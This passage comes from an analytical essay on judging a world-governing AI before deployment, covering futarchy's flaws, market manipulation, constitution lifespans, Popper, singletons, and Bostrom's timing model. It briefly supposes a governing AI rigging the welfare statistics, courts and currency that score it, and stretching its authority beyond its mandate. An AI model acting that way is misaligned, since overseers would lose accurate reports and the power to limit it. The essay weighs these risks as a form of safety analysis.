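That price correctly forecasts welfare after a deployment that follows the report. But someone who compared 68 with 60 and deployed the AI that afternoon would get welfare of 50.

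The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2025), in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, argues that this defect undermines the whole idea. A decision-maker needs to know what a decision would cause, but a conditional market estimates how things go in the cases where people make that decision. Dynomight's example is a company whose chair may have come to hate its chief executive. If she fires him, traders will infer that the hatred is real and that she may damage the company in other ways. They may therefore expect a lower share price if she fires him, even if they think his replacement would be slightly better. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* raised the same problem in 2015, using bets on a presidential election as its example.

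Dynomight also proves that no payout formula can solve this as long as organisers cancel bets when the final price is too low. In the AI example, deploying the AI in the cases where people reject it would have yielded 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 20 = 32. Another trader might agree about everything else but think those cases would have yielded 60, so she should value immediate deployment at 64 instead of 50. Yet both traders will pay 68, because they disagree only about cases in which they get their money back.

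### Hanson's replies

Hanson had discussed this problem for years under the name *decision selection bias*. *Decision Selection Bias* gives an example in which traders estimate a company's share price if it keeps its chief executive and if it dismisses them. The prices wrongly favour keeping the chief executive, because the board will decide using facts that traders lack. Hanson designed the example to be as bad as possible, and after trying other relationships between the two share prices, he concludes that the problem is rare. He thinks conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision is based on different information from the prices.

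Dynomight doubts that even putting the market in charge would help, and illustrates why with a bet on two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of always landing heads and a 41 percent chance of always landing tails. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 for heads and cancel the other market. Traders should pay more for B, even though it is less likely to land heads, because if others find out that it always lands heads, its price will rise and it will be flipped, and if they find out that it always lands tails, its buyers will get a refund.

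Bolton Bailey turned this into a real market and revealed the truth about coin B a day before trading closed. Traders bid B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted. But by the close they knew what B was, so the prices at the moment of decision were right. Dynomight then described a version in which the closing time is random. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the markets close and a 1 in 30 chance that the organisers reveal coin B, so half the time trading ends before anyone learns the truth. If traders bid sensibly, the price U of coin B before the reveal satisfies

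U = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × U),

which gives about 74 cents. By the same reasoning a coin B with only a 50 percent chance of heads would trade at 67 cents and still beat coin A.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices in both versions are badly biased, but argues that the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information arrives and then someone decides. Organisers can avoid this sequence by letting insiders trade and by announcing the decision just before they make it. If they don't know when they will want to decide, they can hold a market at each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options.

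This works in the AI example. With three markets, "deploy now" would trade at 50 and "never deploy" at 60. Waiting for the report leads to deployment half the time, so "wait" would trade at ½ × 68 + ½ × 60 = 64. The best option, waiting, now has the highest price, and nobody can mistake 68 for the value of deploying now.

The hardest case to settle is one where the decision follows the prices automatically, with no further information. Dynomight notes that a trader still doesn't know what the other traders know, so the closing price gives her new information and she should account for that in her bid. A reader of Dynomight's post replied that the incentive to adjust bids this way fades as a contract nears winning. Someone might bid up a foolish medical treatment while its market seems sure to be cancelled, but would sell if patients were about to receive it. So the prices of losing options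 may be wrong even when the winner is right.

That reply is plausible for many decisions, but prices can still misstate the policy's effect if they don't fully reflect traders' private information. Suppose the world's economy is equally likely to be strong or fragile. Without the AI, welfare would be 70 in a strong economy and 40 in a fragile one, and the AI would lower either figure by 5. Traders have scattered hints about the economy, and they expect the market to lead people to deploy the AI in 80 percent of strong economies and 20 percent of fragile ones. Welfare then averages 59 when people deploy the AI and 46 when they don't. Traders would price the AI as if it added 13 points, although it lowers welfare by 5.

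Hanson's remedies should shrink such gaps, perhaps to almost nothing, and produce an accurate summary of what traders believe. But a market rewards people for revealing what they know, and neither traders nor any other evaluators could tell world A from world B.

### Honest forecasts and random choices

Traders might also have a reason to lie. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that Hanson's original design does not reward accuracy the way an ordinary prediction market does. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) works through an example.

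A company will invest in whichever of solar and wind power looks more likely to make a profit. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's true chance is only 1/3. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company will choose wind, the organisers will void the solar market, and she will earn nothing because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company will choose solar, and under the scoring rule in the example she can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for improving the solar forecast. Nobody will test her false claim about wind. The company ends up with a 1/3 chance of profit when it could have had 2/5.

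Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market gives traders a strict incentive to be honest only if the decision-maker might choose any of the options, however bad the forecasts for it. If the company sometimes chose at random, it might build the wind farm despite a bad forecast, and the expert's lie could cost her money. The organisers also have to scale up the payouts on unlikely options, so that a market with a 1 in 100 chance of counting pays 100 times as much when it does. Importance sampling applies the same correction to rare decisions in an archive.

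The rule is very unattractive for an irreversible choice, because people must sometimes hand the world to an AI that the market has rejected. If the market rejects the latest AI every year for a century, and each rejected AI still has a 1 percent chance of being given power, the chance that at least one of them gets it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The organisers could lower the yearly probability to one in a million, but then a $10 prize would have to become $10 million. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that small probabilities make rewards highly variable and expose the decision-maker to large worst-case losses. Traders would also have to believe that people would follow the random draw, and I suspect few traders would.

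Hanson suggests a less disruptive kind of randomness, randomly rejecting about 5 percent of the changes that the market has approved. An organisation loses little by occasionally leaving things as they are. But Hanson acknowledges that this mainly improves the estimates of what happens *without* a change. People already know more about life without a governing AI than about life with one.

Some designs avoid randomizing the decision. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) finds that the decision can follow people's reports if they all report without seeing one another's, because each of them is then unsure what the decision will be. That result requires further technical conditions, and the design gives up the running price from which traders learn. Chen and colleagues propose asking a single expert to recommend an option and rewarding her according to how well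 it turns out, so that she has no reason to misreport the best choice. For a governing AI, this would produce a recommendation but no trustworthy estimate of V(π), and the expert would have to be alive and solvent when the results came in.

### What a winning bet would be worth

If the AI ruins the economy, the dollars won by betting on ruin may buy very little, so people won't pay much for that bet today.

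Let r be the true probability of the bad outcome, and let m be how much a dollar is worth there compared with a dollar in the good outcome. A trader who weighs her gains and losses this way will pay up to

price = r × m / (r × m + 1 − r)

for a contract that pays $1 in the bad outcome. These are the prices for a true risk of 20 percent:

| Worth of a dollar in the bad outcome (m) | Price of the 20% risk |
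|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0% |

A bet on human extinction belongs in the bottom row because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings. Its price would therefore be zero whether the risk was one in a billion or one in two.

An evaluator who knew m could calculate the risk from the price. But a price of 2.4 percent is consistent with a risk of about 5 percent if m is 0.5, and with a risk of 33 percent if m is 0.05. How the AI governs would largely determine m, so estimating m means forecasting much of what the market was supposed to forecast. The price can also overstate the risk. If the good outcome is so abundant that money hardly matters there, and a dollar is worth ten times as much in the bad outcome, a 20 percent risk would produce a price of 71 percent.

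Delay weakens the incentive further. Suppose a trader is sure that a contract trading at 50 cents is worth 60, but it will pay out only after the AI has governed for a century. Her expected profit is 20 percent over a hundred years, or less than 0.2 percent a year, and she could earn more from a savings account. Organisers could remove most of this disadvantage by investing the stakes and paying the growth to the winners, but her winnings would still go to her descendants. She could sell earlier, but her profit would then depend on how other traders, who face the same delay, valued the contract at the time.

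### Traders who care about the decision

In an ordinary prediction market, someone who pushes the price away from its true value lets other traders profit by pushing it back. Keeping the price wrong becomes more expensive as the number of informed traders grows.

Refunds weaken this protection. Suppose the AI is worth 50 and doing without it is worth 60, and a company that would profit from the AI's deployment sells "without AI" contracts until their price falls to 45. If the trick works, people deploy the AI, the organisers cancel those trades, and the company loses only the use of its money for a while. A trader who bought at 45 also gets a refund, so she profits only if she and others buy enough to change the decision. The result may therefore depend on who has more money.

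Random settlement creates a similar opening. If organisers let bets count only 1 percent of the time and otherwise follow the prices, a company that could secure a $1 billion contract by manipulating them would break even on average with as much as $99 billion to lose. Honest traders would need capital to oppose it, and 99 percent of the time they would earn nothing. (Lenders could reduce that burden by selling cheap guarantees that pay only in the random 1 percent.)

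Some cryptocurrency projects already use futarchy, comparing the price of their token if a proposal passes with its price if the proposal fails. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes how a proposer can raise the first price above the second without adding matching value for token holders. The remedies it considers require human reviewers, and it concludes that a robust version of futarchy cannot yet run entirely on its own. A governing AI's developers would face the same attacks with far more at stake.

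A governing AI could also influence the result after deployment. It might control the statistics office that publishes the welfare index, the courts that hear disputes about bets, and the currency in which winners are paid. An AI that held "high welfare" contracts, or wanted to look successful, could raise the index without making anyone better off. Organisers could appoint independent judges, but the judges would have to stay independent under the AI's rule until the bets were settled.

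Whether the AI itself should trade beforehand is a harder question. Hanson wants insiders to trade because their trades add what they know to the price, and no trader would know more about the AI's plans. But the AI would also be better placed than other traders to make its own bets come true. Copies of one AI model could also make a market look deeper than it is. If the copies misjudged how people will react to AI rule, they would probably all make the same mistake, whereas human traders' mistakes may differ and partly cancel out.

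### Scoring forecasts without the outcome

Organisers can shorten the wait by having traders bet on early results, such as the index in the AI's fifth year. This solves the problem of payment if money still works by then. But predicting year one hundred from year five would require the surrogacy and comparability assumptions, which nobody can check for a first governing AI. In world B, traders would correctly forecast a good fifth year and collect their winnings while people's skills were declining.

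*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) proposes a more radical remedy, which scores forecasts without using the outcome at all. People make forecasts one after another, and each can see the earlier ones. The market has some chance of closing after each forecast. When it closes, the organisers score most of the earlier forecasters by how close they came to the last forecast.

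Scoring forecasters against the last forecast can reward honesty because the last forecaster has the most information. Suppose you think there is a 30 percent chance that an AI will fail an audit. You expect a later forecaster to see one more test result and settle on either 20 or 40 percent, with equal probability. The average is 30, so reporting 30 gives you the highest expected score under the paper's scoring rule. The paper proves that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that if everyone else is honest, you can gain at most a small amount by being dishonest. The result requires forecasters to share a starting point and to have real information that others lack.

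*Reciprocal scoring*, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, is similar. Organisers pay forecasters according to how closely they predict what another group of skilled forecasters will say. On questions whose answers later became known, these forecasters were about as accurate as those paid for accuracy.

Both methods could be useful for questions that would take a century to resolve, and they avoid the problem of paying winners in a ruined world. But neither adds evidence about that world, and everyone can earn a high score by agreeing on an uninformed number. In the mid-2000s, Ford ran markets in which employees bet on whether proposed car features would appeal to customers. Paying out on the real research would have revealed confidential results, so the company switched to rewarding traders for guessing one another's opinions, and the markets lost their value as forecasts.

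### Small markets and AI forecasters

Outside cryptocurrency, real uses of futarchy are few and small. In *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy*, a blogger opened markets on the results of randomised self-experiments to help choose which ones to run. Two of the experiments, on working in timed blocks and on vitamin D, were complete when the post appeared. The 0.836 bits measure how much the two results should raise confidence in futarchy, though the blogger calls the calculation "very bad statistical practice". Still, the design was sound in one important respect, because a randomised experiment has a definite answer about cause and effect.

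AI systems may soon do much of the forecasting. In public tests in late 2025, the best language models were still somewhat less accurate than the best human forecasters, but the gap had been narrowing, and the models of 2026 may well have closed it. AI forecasters are also cheap enough to answer thousands of questions that would never attract human traders. But the public tests use questions that resolve within months or a few years, and many have close precedents. A good score on elections and interest rates is weak evidence of skill at forecasting a century of AI rule, for the same reason that success in reproducing the past is weak evidence that a simulation can predict that century.

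AI forecasters also face the problem of causation. FutureSearch, a company that builds them, warns that the most frightening failure is when a decision-maker unknowingly treats a non-causal forecast as causal. It has no general solution, but thinks a conditional forecast can serve for decisions such as awarding grants if a specific person or group is deciding, they supply the context, and the decision is both soon and hard to undo.

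A decision to deploy a governing AI could meet all four conditions. The decision-makers could open their files to the forecasters and act the next day, leaving little time for new information to arrive between the price and the decision, which is the sequence Hanson warns about. The decision would certainly be hard to undo, which makes the forecast easier to interpret because forecasters don't have to allow for a change of mind, but also makes an error much more harmful. Meeting the conditions would establish what the forecast was about, but its accuracy would still depend on knowledge of how people respond to AI rule.

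### Questions that markets could answer

Most of Hanson's examples concern narrower questions than the fate of the world. Open Philanthropy's notes from a conversation with him (2014) describe an aid organisation that uses markets to estimate how much a water purification project would reduce deaths in a region, and compares it with other projects competing for the same money. Such questions resolve soon, bets on them are paid in a currency that keeps its value, and outsiders can measure the answer.

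Developers of a governing AI could find many similar questions in the early stages of a rollout. Suppose 40 towns offer to let an AI run their water systems for three years, and organisers choose 20 by lot. Traders bet beforehand on the difference in days of shortage between the two groups. Because the towns are chosen by lot, the price reflects the AI's expected effect rather than differences between towns that like AI and towns that don't. If there are ten candidate AIs, the organisers could open a market on each, then run the trial for the two with the best prices and a third chosen at random from the rest. Traders would have a reason to bet honestly on every candidate because any of them might be tried, and a bad pick would inconvenience a few towns.

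Markets might be most useful for revealing things that evaluators had not thought to measure. In the country that was losing its water engineers, lecturers would have seen applications falling before the courses closed. If anyone could propose a contract, a lecturer might have opened a market on whether the courses would survive another five years, and everyone else would have learned of the problem from the falling price while the handovers could still be stopped. This works only if somebody has noticed the decline, but that person doesn't have to be an evaluator.

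People could run a market on the AI's century in power alongside these smaller ones. A low price would be a reason to stop and ask what the sellers knew. A high price would be a much weaker reason to go ahead, because traders could set it either if they expected success or if they expected that nobody could collect after a disaster.

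## Human governments are untested too, so why ask more of an AI?

In the earlier example, the contract on life without the AI traded at $60, and nobody has tested that forecast either. People adopted most of their important institutions without knowing what the total effect would be. The framers of the US Constitution could not test it on another America first. Legislatures created central banks without knowing their effects over a century. Nuclear-armed states adopted deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. No trial could show whether the threat would keep preventing attacks for generations, and its failure could have killed hundreds of millions of people.

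Keeping present institutions is also a policy with an unknown value. No past government has had to deal with engineered viruses that a small group could make, so the historical record doesn't cover this case either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* summarises his more general argument that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends partly on what people will discover, and anyone who could predict a discovery would already know it. The argument leaves room for rough probabilities, but it applies to a century of human government as much as to a century of AI rule.

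Carrying on as we are is also harmful. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, many of which he thinks a superintelligent AI could prevent.

Being unable to measure a governing AI's value in advance is not enough by itself to reject it, because nobody can measure the alternatives in advance either, and people have to live under some form of government. Asking more of the AI makes sense only if its rule would differ from human government in ways that make a mistake more likely, harder to notice or harder to undo.

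### How the two cases differ

| Feature | Human governments | A world-governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Separate governments | About 200 states | One |
| Replacing rulers | Elections, term limits, death, revolt | Only a power of dismissal that still works |
| Speed of change | Major rules change over months or years | Rules could change daily |
| Human cooperation | Rulers need soldiers, clerks and taxpayers | Machines could do much of this work |
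| Similar past cases | Hundreds of constitutions | None |

Constitutions show how much the first two rows matter. Zachary Elkins and Tom Ginsburg, two University of Illinois professors, set out to analyse some 760 national constitutions adopted since the American one (University of Illinois, 2007). The average constitution lasted 16 years. The average in Latin America was 12.4 years, and the typical African constitution lasted about 10.

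The median lifespan of a national constitution is nine years according to the publisher's description of Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, but nineteen according to another description of the book by Elkins and colleagues. The lower figure fits better with an average of 16 years, because a few very old constitutions pull the average above the median.

These figures show that people can get rid of a constitution and write another, and that later drafters have hundreds of attempts to learn from. Someone defending the AI could also take them as evidence that human constitution-writing usually fails, and replacement isn't always peaceful or an improvement. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, describe ambitious leaders as a principal threat to constitutions and find that wars and other crises destabilise them.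 Still, when one country's constitution collapses, other countries usually keep functioning.

There is much less evidence about arrangements that last a century. A study by Ginsburg and Melton, reported in The Local, found that only 14 of 900 national constitutions had reached the age of 100, though many of the rest were too young to have done so. Norway's was one of the 14. Ginsburg and Melton credit its long life to how easily Norwegians can amend it, by proposing a change after one general election and voting on it after the next. An AI with a fixed mandate for a century would need to last longer than nearly all constitutions have, without the flexibility that helped Norway's survive.

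The faster a government changes its rules, the harder it is for people to trace a mistake. Suppose a harm takes two years to show. A parliament that changes one major rule a year will have made two changes by then, while an AI that changes one a day will have made 730, any of which could be the cause. People could require the AI to move slowly, but it would then lose some of its advantage in an emergency.

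A human ruler who orders a massacre needs many people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse, delay or warn the victims. This check has often failed, and it can also block good reforms. But an AI that controlled automated police and power stations could act without much of this cooperation, so people would lose both a check on its mistakes and a sign that something was wrong.

Nuclear deterrence has more in common with the right-hand column of the table. The nuclear powers share one world, a failure could be irreversible, and there is no similar world without nuclear weapons to compare with ours. More than 75 years have passed without a nuclear war since a second country acquired the bomb. By the rule for clean records, this shows only that the risk is below about 4 percent a year, even assuming it was the same every year. And if there had been a nuclear war, there might be nobody left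 to study the record. Deterrence is therefore weak support for taking another gamble of this kind. Consistency would also require people to ask more of nuclear strategy.

### Changing one institution at a time

Popper argued for gradual reform in a 1940 lecture, *Ideal and Reality in Society*, which the software blogger leontrolski (2022) reproduces in *Karl Popper on rewrites*. Popper contrasts the "piecemeal" reformer, who changes one institution such as health insurance, with the "Utopian" reformer, who rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint. If the insurance scheme goes wrong, the damage is limited and people can adjust the scheme fairly easily. People also find it easier to agree on which evils to fight than on what an ideal society is, just as they could agree that a famine is bad without settling the rest of U.

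Popper counts a new tax or a change in criminal punishment as a social experiment under real conditions, because the rest of society goes on around it. The Utopian reformer objects that small experiments are unrealistic, since socialism in one village would reveal little about socialism in a country. Popper agrees about the village, but thinks the reformer wrongly assumes that every experiment must remake a whole society, even a tiny one.

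He also answers the comparison with engineers, who plan entire factories in advance. They can do so because they have already made mistakes with earlier machines and corrected them one at a time. In his view, wholesale planning works only within the range of that experience. This partly answers the objection about constitutions, because the American framers made a large change at once but had already seen state constitutions and elected assemblies at work.

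Some changes have to be made all at once. Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right on a single day in 1967, because switching half the drivers first would have been deadly. But Swedish planners already knew from other countries that driving on the right worked. A world-governing AI might likewise need full authority to end wars between states, but its designers could not first see how such an AI had worked in another world.

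Popper's lecture also explains why a well-meaning dictator has trouble learning. Authoritarian rule discourages criticism, so the dictator rarely hears that a measure has failed. Rebuilding a society also causes years of inconvenience, so the dictator has to ignore many complaints and will ignore some justified ones. A governing AI might do better, since it could read every complaint and need not punish anyone for making one. It would still have to decide which complaints showed that its plan was wrong and which were about inconvenience the plan was expected to cause.

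Popper adds that a dictator's successors may abandon the plan, in which case people will have suffered for nothing. An AI would not grow old, which removes part of this problem. But Popper also expected ideals to change during the work, and an AI that kept to the original plan might spend decades building something people no longer wanted.

### One system or several

Bostrom calls a world order with a single decision-maker at the top a "singleton". A serious argument for giving authority to one AI instead of several is that a singleton could prevent wars and arms races between rivals, which no competitor can end by behaving well. Competing AI systems could create similar problems. Trivedi and colleagues imagine three restaurant-booking systems that each make false reservations to secure tables for their own users. The restaurants respond by overbooking, and people go without dinner while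 tables stand empty. Each system has done its job well, but a single system would have had no reason to make false reservations.

Whether one system would be safer depends on what the others can do when one goes wrong. Suppose every AI has a 5 percent chance of a catastrophic fault. With one AI in charge, the risk is 5 percent. With five AIs whose faults are independent, the risk depends on the situation:

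| If there are five AIs | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One faulty AI is enough to ruin the world | 23% |
| A sound majority can always stop the faulty ones | 0.1% |
| All five share the same fault, and nobody else can stop them | 5% |

The first row favours a single AI, and could describe a world where any AI could release a virus that the others could not contain. The second favours several AIs, and might describe fraud or a slow seizure of power, which rivals could notice and resist. In the third row, having several AIs gives no protection, which could happen if developers trained them all on similar data with similar methods. The figures also leave out wars between sound AIs with conflicting aims. Counting these would strengthen the case for having only one.

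A single AI would have no independent check of equal ability. Legislators have separate checks on a central bank, so if its published minutes are uninformative, they can still question its officials or replace its leaders. Rost expects such checks to fail together under a far more capable AI, because they all depend on people being able to judge its work.

If three independent checks each miss 20 percent of serious errors, all three miss the same error only 0.8 percent of the time. If they all rely on one group's judgement, they could all miss the same 20 percent. Human checks can fail together too, and Rost cites the financial crisis of 2007–2008 as an example. He suggests that several AI systems with different objectives could check one another, but this would lose some of the unity that makes a singleton attractive.

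### The cost of waiting

Bostrom's 2026 paper compares launching a superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a fatal disease. Someone who refuses the operation avoids the danger on the table but is still dying of the disease. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it succeeds and keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they can expect about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it increases average life expectancy when

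(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 percent.

A later version of the model lets people wait while researchers make the AI safer. If the initial risk of killing everyone is 50 percent, Bostrom's formula gives these waiting times:

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best time to wait |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
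| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

If safety improves very slowly, people die during the wait and little is gained, and if it improves very fast, the safety work is soon finished. In more detailed models, Bostrom often finds that the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push development to less careful countries or lead to oppressive enforcement.

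Bostrom's paper considers only people already alive. Counting future generations would make extinction much worse, and Bostrom says a full judgement would have to include considerations he leaves out. Maximising average life expectancy is also open to question. Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, killing 97 percent of humanity to give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each would be acceptable under the model, since 0.03 × 1,400 = 42. Häggström calls the paper's support for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

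The waiting times also depend on knowing the risk and how fast it falls. In one version, people learn about the risk from tests, and Bostrom assumes that the chance of failing a test equals the chance of catastrophe at that moment. A fault that appeared only once the AI governed the world would make this assumption false.

Most of the benefit in these calculations comes from medicine. Curing cancer requires laboratories and clinical trials, and an AI could help with both without controlling armies or writing laws. Bostrom notes that if more limited AI systems produced effective treatments for ageing, people could accept a much longer wait before launching a superintelligent one. The harm from delay is therefore a strong reason to develop useful AI soon, but it is a reason to grant an AI open-ended authority only when people could not get the benefits otherwise.

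### The value of being able to go back

Waiting can also be worthwhile because people may learn something before they commit. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced a way to value this chance to learn, and that value is now called *quasi-option value*. The OECD defines it as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment.

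Suppose a new policy would bring +100 with probability 0.7 and −100 with probability 0.3, and carrying on without it is worth 0. Adopting it irrevocably is worth

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40.

If people could learn whether the policy was good or bad before deciding, without losing any value to the test, they would adopt it only if it was good, for an expected value of 0.7 × 100 = 70. Adopting the policy at once is worth 40, so the quasi-option value is 70 − 40 = 30. A reversible trial that reveals the truth before the decision but reduces expected value by 10 is worth 60, still 20 more than adopting at once. A trial that reveals the truth only after the decision is final adds nothing, and if it also reduces expected value by 10, it leaves people with 30.

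Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain that the argument for waiting depends on where the information comes from. Waiting to cut down a forest gives biologists time to study the medicinal value of its plants, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. When people can learn only by acting, the case for some action becomes stronger.

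People can learn how a society responds to AI rule only by trying it, just as they can learn whether a field holds oil only by drilling. This counts against simply waiting. Fisher and Hanemann add that the amount of action needed to learn also matters. One exploratory well may be enough to find oil, but a trial in one city would reveal only some of an AI's faults.

To allow for this, let d be the chance that a trial exposes a bad policy in time to stop it. If a good policy always passes, the trial is worth 30 + 30d. Immediate adoption is worth 40, so the trial is better only if d is more than one third. An evaluator who thought a city trial would catch only 20 percent of bad governing AIs would value the trial at 36, and would do better to adopt the AI at once.

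That result relies on knowing that the AI has a 70 percent chance of being good. If p is that chance, and a trial costing 10 always reveals the truth in time, the values are:

| Chance that the policy is good (p) | Adopt irrevocably | Reversible trial first | Carry on without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −90 | −5 | 0 |
| 30% | −40 | 20 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 70% | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| 95% | 90 | 85 | 0 |

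The trial is best for any p between 10 and 90 percent, so people who disagree widely about the AI's chances could still agree to try it, provided they could really reverse the trial. Without a reversible trial, they would have to decide whether p was above or below 50 percent, and they have little evidence for deciding that about a first governing AI.

### Which conclusion follows?

An AI should have to meet a higher standard of proof if people could not undo its mistakes as they can replace a failed constitution. The objection that human governments are also untested does not show that the AI's mistakes could be undone. In the example, people need to believe that p is above 50 percent to justify irrevocable adoption, but only above 10 percent for the reversible trial. The higher standard would also apply to a human government that proposed to rule the world permanently, and a lower one would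 apply to an AI that people could reliably remove.

A *limited mandate* makes sense if limited authority would provide most of the benefits and the limits would hold. Medicine makes the first premise plausible, but the second is harder to secure. Rost expects an AI's authority to grow, partly because crises create pressure for it to act outside its mandate and because problems rarely stay within one field. An AI in charge of public health might need to control travel during an epidemic, then food supplies, then the police. He thinks independent review of the mandate's boundaries could help, but the reviewers would have to be able to tell a real necessity from a convenient argument.

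*Accepting an untested gamble* is justified if the alternative is bad enough and no reversible option would do better in time. Let s be the value of carrying on without the AI, which the example set at 0. If the trial fails, people return to s, so the trial is worth 60 + 0.3s. Immediate adoption is still worth 40, so it is better than the trial when s is below about −67. Immediate adoption could be the right choice if human governments were about to start a war that only the AI could prevent. But justifying it requires reliable forecasts of life with and without the AI, and people who wanted the AI in power would have a reason to exaggerate the danger.

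According to Rost, the Senate of republican Rome could respond to an emergency by appointing a dictator for at most six months to preserve the existing order, with no right to change it. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks the arrangement worked partly because a dictator lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he refused. Without such pressure, emergency powers have tended to grow and persist. People who gave an AI emergency authority over the world could set the same six-month limit, but they would need a way to enforce it after six months of AI rule.
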